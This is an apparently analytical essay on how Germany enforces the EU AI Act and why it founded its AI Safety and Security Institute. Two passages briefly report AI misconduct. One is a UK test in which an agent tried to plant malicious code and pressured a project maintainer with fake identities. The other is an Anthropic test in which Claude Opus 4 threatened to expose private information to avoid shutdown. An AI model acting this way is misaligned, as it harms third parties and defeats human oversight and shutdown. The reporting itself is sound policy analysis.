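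The AI Act requires an independent supervisor for AI systems used in policing, border control and justice, so a separate chamber oversees them. It consists of the agency's president and two vice-presidents, may not take instructions from anyone, and reports to the Bundestag every year. The chamber checks the systems themselves and does not review whether police were right to use one in a particular case. It mainly covers federal bodies such as the Federal Police, because most police forces and courts in Germany belong to the states, whose public bodies have their own supervisors.

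The rule on taxes shows how much control a ministry can keep over its own field. If the Federal Network Agency suspects a federal tax authority of breaking the AI Act, the agency needs the Finance Ministry's agreement before taking enforcement action. If they do not agree by the agency's deadline, the case passes to the Finance Ministry, which would then be supervising its own administration.

### What industry and critics think of it

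Companies mostly welcomed the law, partly because they had waited so long for it. Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) called it good news for legal certainty. Bitkom had been more cautious in February, when its *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026) said the law would decide whether the Act became a project for innovation or for bureaucracy. The industry federation BDI had wanted something more ambitious, and its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Zügige Umsetzung des Durchführungsgesetzes der KI-Verordnung vorantreiben* (2025), calls for a new digital regulator under the Digital Ministry while keeping the sector authorities.

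The internet industry association eco (2026) objected that the Federal Network Agency's coordination centre cannot give the other authorities instructions. The centre advises them and tries to get them to answer legal questions consistently. Before the vote, the Bundestag slightly strengthened the centre, which can now offer training, make non-binding recommendations for inspections, and set up a committee with the states. The government must also review the structure within 18 months and again within three years. These changes do not settle what happens if, for example, BaFin and a state authority interpret the Act differently.

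The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) records the opposition parties' different objections to the law. The AfD saw a bloated bureaucracy spread over six federal and 16 state authorities. The Greens thought supervision was too weak and lacked money and staff. The Left Party doubted that the chamber for police and justice systems was independent enough, because the three people who run it also run the Federal Network Agency. This seems to me the most serious legal objection, since the three are free from instructions in their chamber work but lead an agency that ministries otherwise supervise.

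Creating the Digital Ministry put one ministry in charge of writing the law that implements the EU's AI Act, but left responsibility for enforcement divided. Complaints about this fragmentation are fair, but a single supervisor would have been hard to establish because the AI Act normally leaves regulated products and financial services to the authorities that already oversee them, and the states guard their powers. The coalition's resolution, in the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), keeps the "one-stop shop" as a goal "within the federal order".

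### Germany's position on the Digital Omnibus

While Germany was working on its enforcement law, the EU was already revising the AI Act. The Commission planned to present the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws, on 19 November 2025. In October, Germany sent Brussels a paper of more than ten pages setting out the changes it wanted. It gave its position much earlier in the process than it had on foundation models.

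The paper proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems by one year, which Wildberger had first suggested months earlier. It also proposed a broader exemption for research, including tests in real-world conditions, and the use of criteria besides computing power to decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. Companies with up to 249 employees would get relief that the Act reserves for firms with fewer than ten. heise online warned in *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* that the research exemption could undermine the Act, because companies could describe the training of any AI model as research.

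The Digital Ministry represented this position in public. At a summit in Berlin in November, Wildberger again backed a delay, as did the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff (Euronews, 2025). In April 2026 Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary at the Digital Ministry who had criticised the original deal while in opposition, set out the position on behalf of the whole government in a reply to the Bundesrat.

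According to the Bundesregierung's reply (2026), Germany wanted to spare companies in heavily regulated industries from duplicate checks and to keep simple statistical models, such as linear regression, outside the Act. It also wanted to remove some uses from the high-risk list and let national bodies supervise security authorities' AI. Its most contested request was to abolish the separate assessment of how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights. The government argued that the existing data protection assessment was enough and that its proposals would not reduce the level of protection. This is hard to accept in full because, although the two assessments overlap, a data protection assessment starts from the processing of personal data, and an AI system can treat people unfairly even when it uses their data lawfully.

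Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the ministries agreed. heise online reported weeks of intensive talks within the government before the October paper but named no ministry that objected. The government reached a common position, and there is no sign of open resistance like Wissing's in January 2024. Having one lead ministry probably helped, but the government also had fewer parties to reconcile.

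On 7 May 2026, the EU institutions reached a deal that weakened some duties for industry, postponed others considerably and added a ban on AI applications that create sexualised deepfakes (Köver, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, 2026). The Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Germany got its delay and less double regulation for machinery. Bitkom praised both but thought the deal should have gone further (*EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act*, 2026).

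Trade unionists saw the change for machinery as a loss. It takes machines with AI safety functions out of the high-risk rules that apply directly, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write replacements into the EU's machinery law. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. In Germany, the authorities that inspect such machines can ask the Federal Network Agency's coordination centre for help, because the Bundestag added those authorities to the KI-MIG after the deal.

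## Which ministry is responsible for AI safety?

The Digital Ministry and the Interior Ministry share responsibility for AI safety. Since the summer of 2026, they have handled it through a new AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI). Before that, an authority under the Interior Ministry covered part of the work, and no one was clearly responsible for the rest.

The German word *Sicherheit* means both safety and security. AI safety concerns harm from a model's own behaviour or capabilities. Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security* mentions errors and unexpected behaviour. The extreme case is people losing control of a very capable system. AI security concerns attacks and misuse, for example when criminals manipulate a company's chatbot or use a model to break into its network. In Germany, the BSI, which belongs to the Interior Ministry, handles AI security,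 while the Federal Network Agency, whose AI work the Digital Ministry supervises, handles AI safety.

Some cases concern both authorities. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing AI agents with internet access. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. In Germany, both authorities would have had reason to investigate, because the incident was an attack on the project and also involved a model doing something nobody had authorised.

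### The years without an owner

In November 2023 the British government invited 28 countries and the EU to Bletchley Park for a summit on the risks of the most capable AI models. Volker Wissing of the Transport and Digital Ministry represented Germany on 1 November, and Robert Habeck of the Economics Ministry did so on 2 November. Daniela Brönstrup, who headed digital policy at the Economics Ministry, prepared for the summit as Germany's "sherpa", with an official from Wissing's ministry as her deputy.

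The Research and Labour Ministries, two of the three ministries behind the national AI strategy, did not attend the Bletchley Park summit. The government explained in its *Internationaler Gipfel und Deklaration zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Bletchley Park* that research and the effects of AI on work were not the summit's main subjects. The document does not mention the Interior Ministry, although the summit was about risks to national and international security.

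The participants in the Bletchley Declaration agreed to identify shared risks, study them together, develop safety tests, and build up the public sector's capacity for this work. Britain and the United States announced safety institutes at about the same time. The AfD asked in the Bundestag whether Germany planned one too and, if not, which existing body could do the job. The Economics Ministry replied for the government on 22 January 2024 but did not name a body. It said Germany was following the British and American plans but had its own approach, which was to regulate AI through the EU's AI Act.

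This answered only part of the question. The AI Act lets the EU's AI Office supervise the most capable models, but it gives the German government no information about what a new model could do to German power stations or banks. The government agreed to vote for the Act only eight days after giving this answer. The AfD also cited press reports that Germany had called for mandatory safety tests at Bletchley and failed to get them, but the government did not comment. If the reports were right, its position had softened quickly, because about two weeks after the summit it proposed self-regulation for foundation models together with France and Italy.

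At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Germany endorsed a statement of intent on AI safety institutes. *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, a position paper from the industry association Bitkom, says that Germany expressly committed itself to supporting the creation or expansion of such institutes and comparable bodies. The government, by contrast, stressed cooperation on safety research and said that research programmes and supervisory authorities could also contribute to the planned network (Bundesregierung, 2025), so on its reading Germany could take part through existing programmes and authorities.

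In July 2025, the new Digital Ministry answered for the government when the AfD asked about tests of Claude Opus 4, a model from the American developer Anthropic. In the tests, the model threatened to publish a fictional employee's private information to avoid being shut down. The government said it had no further information about the tests, but drew on several sources about such models, including the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the research. It again pointed to the EU's AI Office and planned no national rules for models. Its position had hardly changed in 18 months, although a different ministry signed this reply.

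The BSI did most of the practical work in these years. Its AI competence centre had four fields: using AI to defend computer systems, protecting AI systems from attack, tracking attacks that use AI, and developing tests and standards (Plattner, 2024, *Herausforderungen der Künstlichen Intelligenz im Kontext der Cybersicherheitsentwicklung*, a presentation by the BSI's president). Only the last, which was meant to make AI "trustworthy" as well as secure, came close to AI safety. The BSI's Saarbrücken office, open since 2021, had about 30 staff and two AI units in November 2025 (Kühn, 2025, *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*).

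Research funding covered safety more directly, but the sums were small. The federal government spent about €9.4 million on interdisciplinary research into safe and ethically responsible AI in 2023 and about €7.9 million in 2024. The university AI centres also did some of this research, and the Research Ministry funded groups of early-career researchers. None of these arrangements made anyone responsible for briefing the chancellor on what the latest AI models could do.

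### The National Security Council's decision

The gap became obvious in spring 2026, when Anthropic warned that its new model, Claude Mythos, could find vulnerabilities in operating systems, and delayed the release. The German government had no access to the model at first, although the BSI was in contact with the company, as dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026) reported. Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release, according to CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*. People in Germany debated whether attackers could use Mythos against the financial system.

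Lobbyists who wanted the government to act had no obvious single ministry to contact. The Bundestag's Lobbyregister (2026) shows that the KI Bundesverband sent its demands on 7 May to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office and the Finance, Justice, Defence, Interior and Digital Ministries, among others. This is weak evidence of confusion about responsibility, because associations often write to many ministries at once.

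On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council decided to set up the institute. Merz's coalition created the council in 2025 to respond to crises and threats. The chancellor chairs it, and members of the government and representatives of the security authorities sit on it, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). At the same meeting, the council discussed the Middle East and the laws on supplying the population in a crisis. AI safety thus reached the top of the government as a security matter, after the ministries for business and digital policy had answered questions about it for years.

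The institute is to analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models, work with similar bodies abroad and help develop common standards. Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger said the next day that the institute should test new models such as Mythos quickly and advise the government.

### Who runs the institute

The DE-AISI started as a "virtual" institute, meaning it relies on the capacities of two existing authorities, the BSI for security and the Federal Network Agency for safety. A Digital Ministry spokesperson said in early August that this core was already working (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026). The government announced the opening in Berlin on 31 August, without a ceremony or photo call (dpa-AFX, *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, 2026).

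The Digital and Interior Ministries jointly set up Germany's AI safety institute, according to a summary of the government's announcement in Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). Each ministry can direct its own side of the institute but not the other's. The Chancellery is also involved because the chancellor chairs the council that made the decision, and it reportedly helped the two ministries choose Berlin. The CDU/CSU runs both ministries, so a dispute between coalition parties like the one over the AI Act in January 2024 is less likely, but the ministries could still disagree over staff, money and who briefs the chancellor.

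The Research Ministry has no stated role. The government could argue at Bletchley that research was a side issue, but this is harder to argue about an institute that is supposed to evaluate models scientifically. Much of Germany's expertise is in publicly funded research centres, and some of their researchers had drawn up a detailed concept for such an institute before the government decided on one. The group included Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and two researchers from CISPA, a centre for information security. Baum warned against simply building another centre, which would add to the fragmentation. The Research Ministry may still become involved through the publicly funded centres.

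The Federal Network Agency is the more surprising of the two partners because it became Germany's central authority for the AI Act only in July 2026, whereas the BSI has had an AI office since 2021. The Act also leaves the supervision of general-purpose models to the EU. The agency does have one person with long experience of AI safety, Brönstrup, who was Germany's sherpa at Bletchley and is now one of its vice-presidents.

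### How much should it cover?

The council's decision was mainly about cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* described the aim as assessing how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany. The announcement in August also mentioned the growing risk of losing control of capable models, and said the institute would look at the opportunities of AI and pass on findings to business and civil society. The Digital Ministry plans to add subjects and capacity in a second phase, but has not said which subjects.

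Bitkom wants what it calls a focused mandate, though it would go well beyond cybersecurity. The mandate would include cyberattacks, the development of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. It would exclude employment, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics because other bodies deal with them. The DFKI researchers want a much broader institute that also examines privacy, human oversight and the use of AI in hiring, healthcare, public services and policing.

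Bitkom has the better case for the first few years. A small institute that covers everything from bioweapons to job applications would probably do little of it well, and German authorities already supervise AI in hiring and policing. But Bitkom's argument that others have these subjects covered is only partly convincing, because those authorities may be able to apply the law but not check a developer's technical claims. Wählisch suggests that the institute could advise them on how to challenge AI companies' assessments, which would help with the broader problems without making the institute responsible for all of them.

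It is also unclear which models the institute should test. Pralle and colleagues argue that it should test more than the general-purpose models that the AI Act classes as posing a systemic risk. A specialised model trained on genomes, for instance, might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. But they also warn that defining the scope too widely could overstretch the institute.

### Will developers share unreleased models?

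The institute is most useful if it can test models before release, but no law requires developers to allow this. Access therefore depends on developers trusting the institute, which may be harder because its two partners are authorities with enforcement powers, one in information security and the other under the AI Act.

Pralle and colleagues write that a developer might fear voluntarily showing the institute a weakness in an unreleased model, because the Federal Network Agency could learn of it and ask the European Commission to use its powers against the developer. The BSI has replied that the DE-AISI will not regulate or carry out market surveillance, and the government also said in its announcement that the institute is not a regulator.

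This reply answers only part of the objection. It describes what the institute will do, but the developer is worried about what the agency might do with information its own staff have obtained. Pralle and colleagues propose that the institute should pass on only general findings to the two authorities, and nothing confidential about a particular developer. That rule would be sensible for a separate institute, but it is hard to apply while the institute consists of the same two authorities, because the testers would have to keep the results from their own employer. The overlap extends to the agency's vice-president, Brönstrup, who belongs to the three-person chamber that supervises AI in policing and justice and who appeared on a panel in September about building the institute.

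The German arrangement is not unusual, though. France's institute also brings together four existing organisations, including some with expertise in regulation. Keeping regulators out does not guarantee access either, since the British institute has no power to regulate and it too depends on companies choosing to cooperate. Bitkom thinks companies cooperate largely because they benefit from the British institute's technical skill. If that is right, hiring excellent staff may matter more for access than where an institute is housed.

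Completely separating the institute from the regulators would create a different problem if the institute found that a model can help someone make a chemical weapon and the developer planned to release it anyway. Wählisch asks which authority could then demand changes, and when the BSI, the Federal Network Agency or the EU's AI Office would have to be told. The government has not published an answer. It could let the institute keep ordinary findings confidential but require it to report serious dangers, and tell developers about this exception before they share anything.

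### Who should lead, and in what legal form?

Bitkom wants the institute attached to the Digital Ministry, with the Chancellery and the Interior and Defence Ministries involved. It argues that a clear lead would keep the strategy coherent, make coordination easier and allow quick decisions. Experience with shared leads on other digital projects supports this.

The argument for sharing responsibility is that the BSI, which answers to the Interior Ministry, has the longest record in the field. An institute under the Digital Ministry alone would have to borrow the BSI's experts or compete with it for the same few specialists. A joint start was therefore the quickest option, and the institute's core was at work within about two months of the decision. This argument is weaker for the second phase, when the institute is supposed to grow and hire its own staff.

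Bitkom and Pralle et al. both favour turning the institute into a GmbH, a limited company, with the federal government as its only owner, mainly because of pay. The *Besserstellungsverbot* normally stops bodies that depend on federal funding from paying staff more than comparable federal employees, and AI safety specialists can earn far more in industry. Pay for these specialists has risen by 45 percent since 2023, according to one payroll company's report.

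The model is the innovation agency SPRIND, which is already a GmbH. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide on higher pay itself when there are compelling reasons. It also lets SPRIND carry over 30 percent of its annual federal funding into later years, which would suit an institute whose priorities can change within weeks. Because these freedoms come from the law, a GmbH without a similar one would gain much less. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public authority could get the same freedoms.

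A company would not automatically be independent either, because the government, as its owner, would appoint the director and could give instructions. Wählisch wants the institute to be free to publish inconvenient findings, and points to the American institute, which the Trump administration renamed in 2025 and directed to give more weight to competitiveness. Founding a company would also reopen the question of which ministry leads, because someone would have to exercise the owner's rights. In July 2026 the government told the Bundestag that it could not yet give details of the long-term legal structure.

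### Where should it be?

There were several possible locations for the institute. Saarland campaigned for Saarbrücken, which has a university, the DFKI, CISPA, two Max Planck Institutes and branches of both the BSI and the Federal Network Agency. The state's premier, Anke Rehlinger, offered to pay the rent for a time. Bavaria proposed Munich, and members of the Bundestag supported Dresden and Darmstadt. Bonn, where the BSI has its headquarters, was another possibility.

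The two ministries and the Chancellery chose Berlin to keep the institute close to the government it advises. This makes sense if much of its work involves urgent briefings and classified material, but it puts the institute far from the BSI's AI office in Saarbrücken, at the other end of the country. The decision covers only the first phase. Saarland's economics minister would have preferred a single decision on the whole institute, and said the state would try again for the second phase.

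### The missing budget

Most German proposals use the British institute as a benchmark. Pralle and colleagues report that the proposed budgets range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year.

| Institute or proposal | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, or more than €76 million | More than 250 |
| Bitkom's proposal for Germany | At least €100 million for the first two years, then at least €75 million a year | Not specified |
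| Lowest German proposal | €60 million a year | Not specified |
| DE-AISI | Not announced | Not announced |
| BSI office in Saarbrücken, November 2025 | Not reported | About 30 |

Bitkom's plan would therefore start at about two thirds of the British budget and roughly match it from the third year. The institute would receive the money only as it recruits top specialists, which reduces the risk of funding an expensive institute that lacks the people to do the work. When Bitkom welcomed the decision in June, it again asked for at least the British level of funding (Bitkom (2026)).

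The government has not said what it will spend on the institute. The August announcement gave no budget or number of posts, and the two ministries had not answered a question about this by the next day, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). Pralle and colleagues, who last updated their report in October, cite only proposals. As long as the institute is virtual, the two authorities can presumably pay for it from their own budgets, but this would leave it far smaller than the British one.

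### Since the opening

At the institute's opening, Wildberger said that Germany needed an institute that could move as fast as the technology, and Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt stressed that people must be able to keep AI under control. *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (heise online, 2026) called Dobrindt's point the institute's motto.

On 17 September Thomas Jarzombek, state secretary at the Digital Ministry, warned on Berlin radio against expecting simple solutions to the dangers of AI, as rbb's *Bundesdigitalministerium* (2026) reported. Six days later, a conference in Berlin held a panel on building the German institute. The AI & Data Summit and Quantum Summit's *Building a German AI Security Institute* (2026) lists three speakers, none of whom had a post at the institute: Brönstrup for the Federal Network Agency, Luise Kranich for the BSI and Konstantin Sietzy for the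 British institute.
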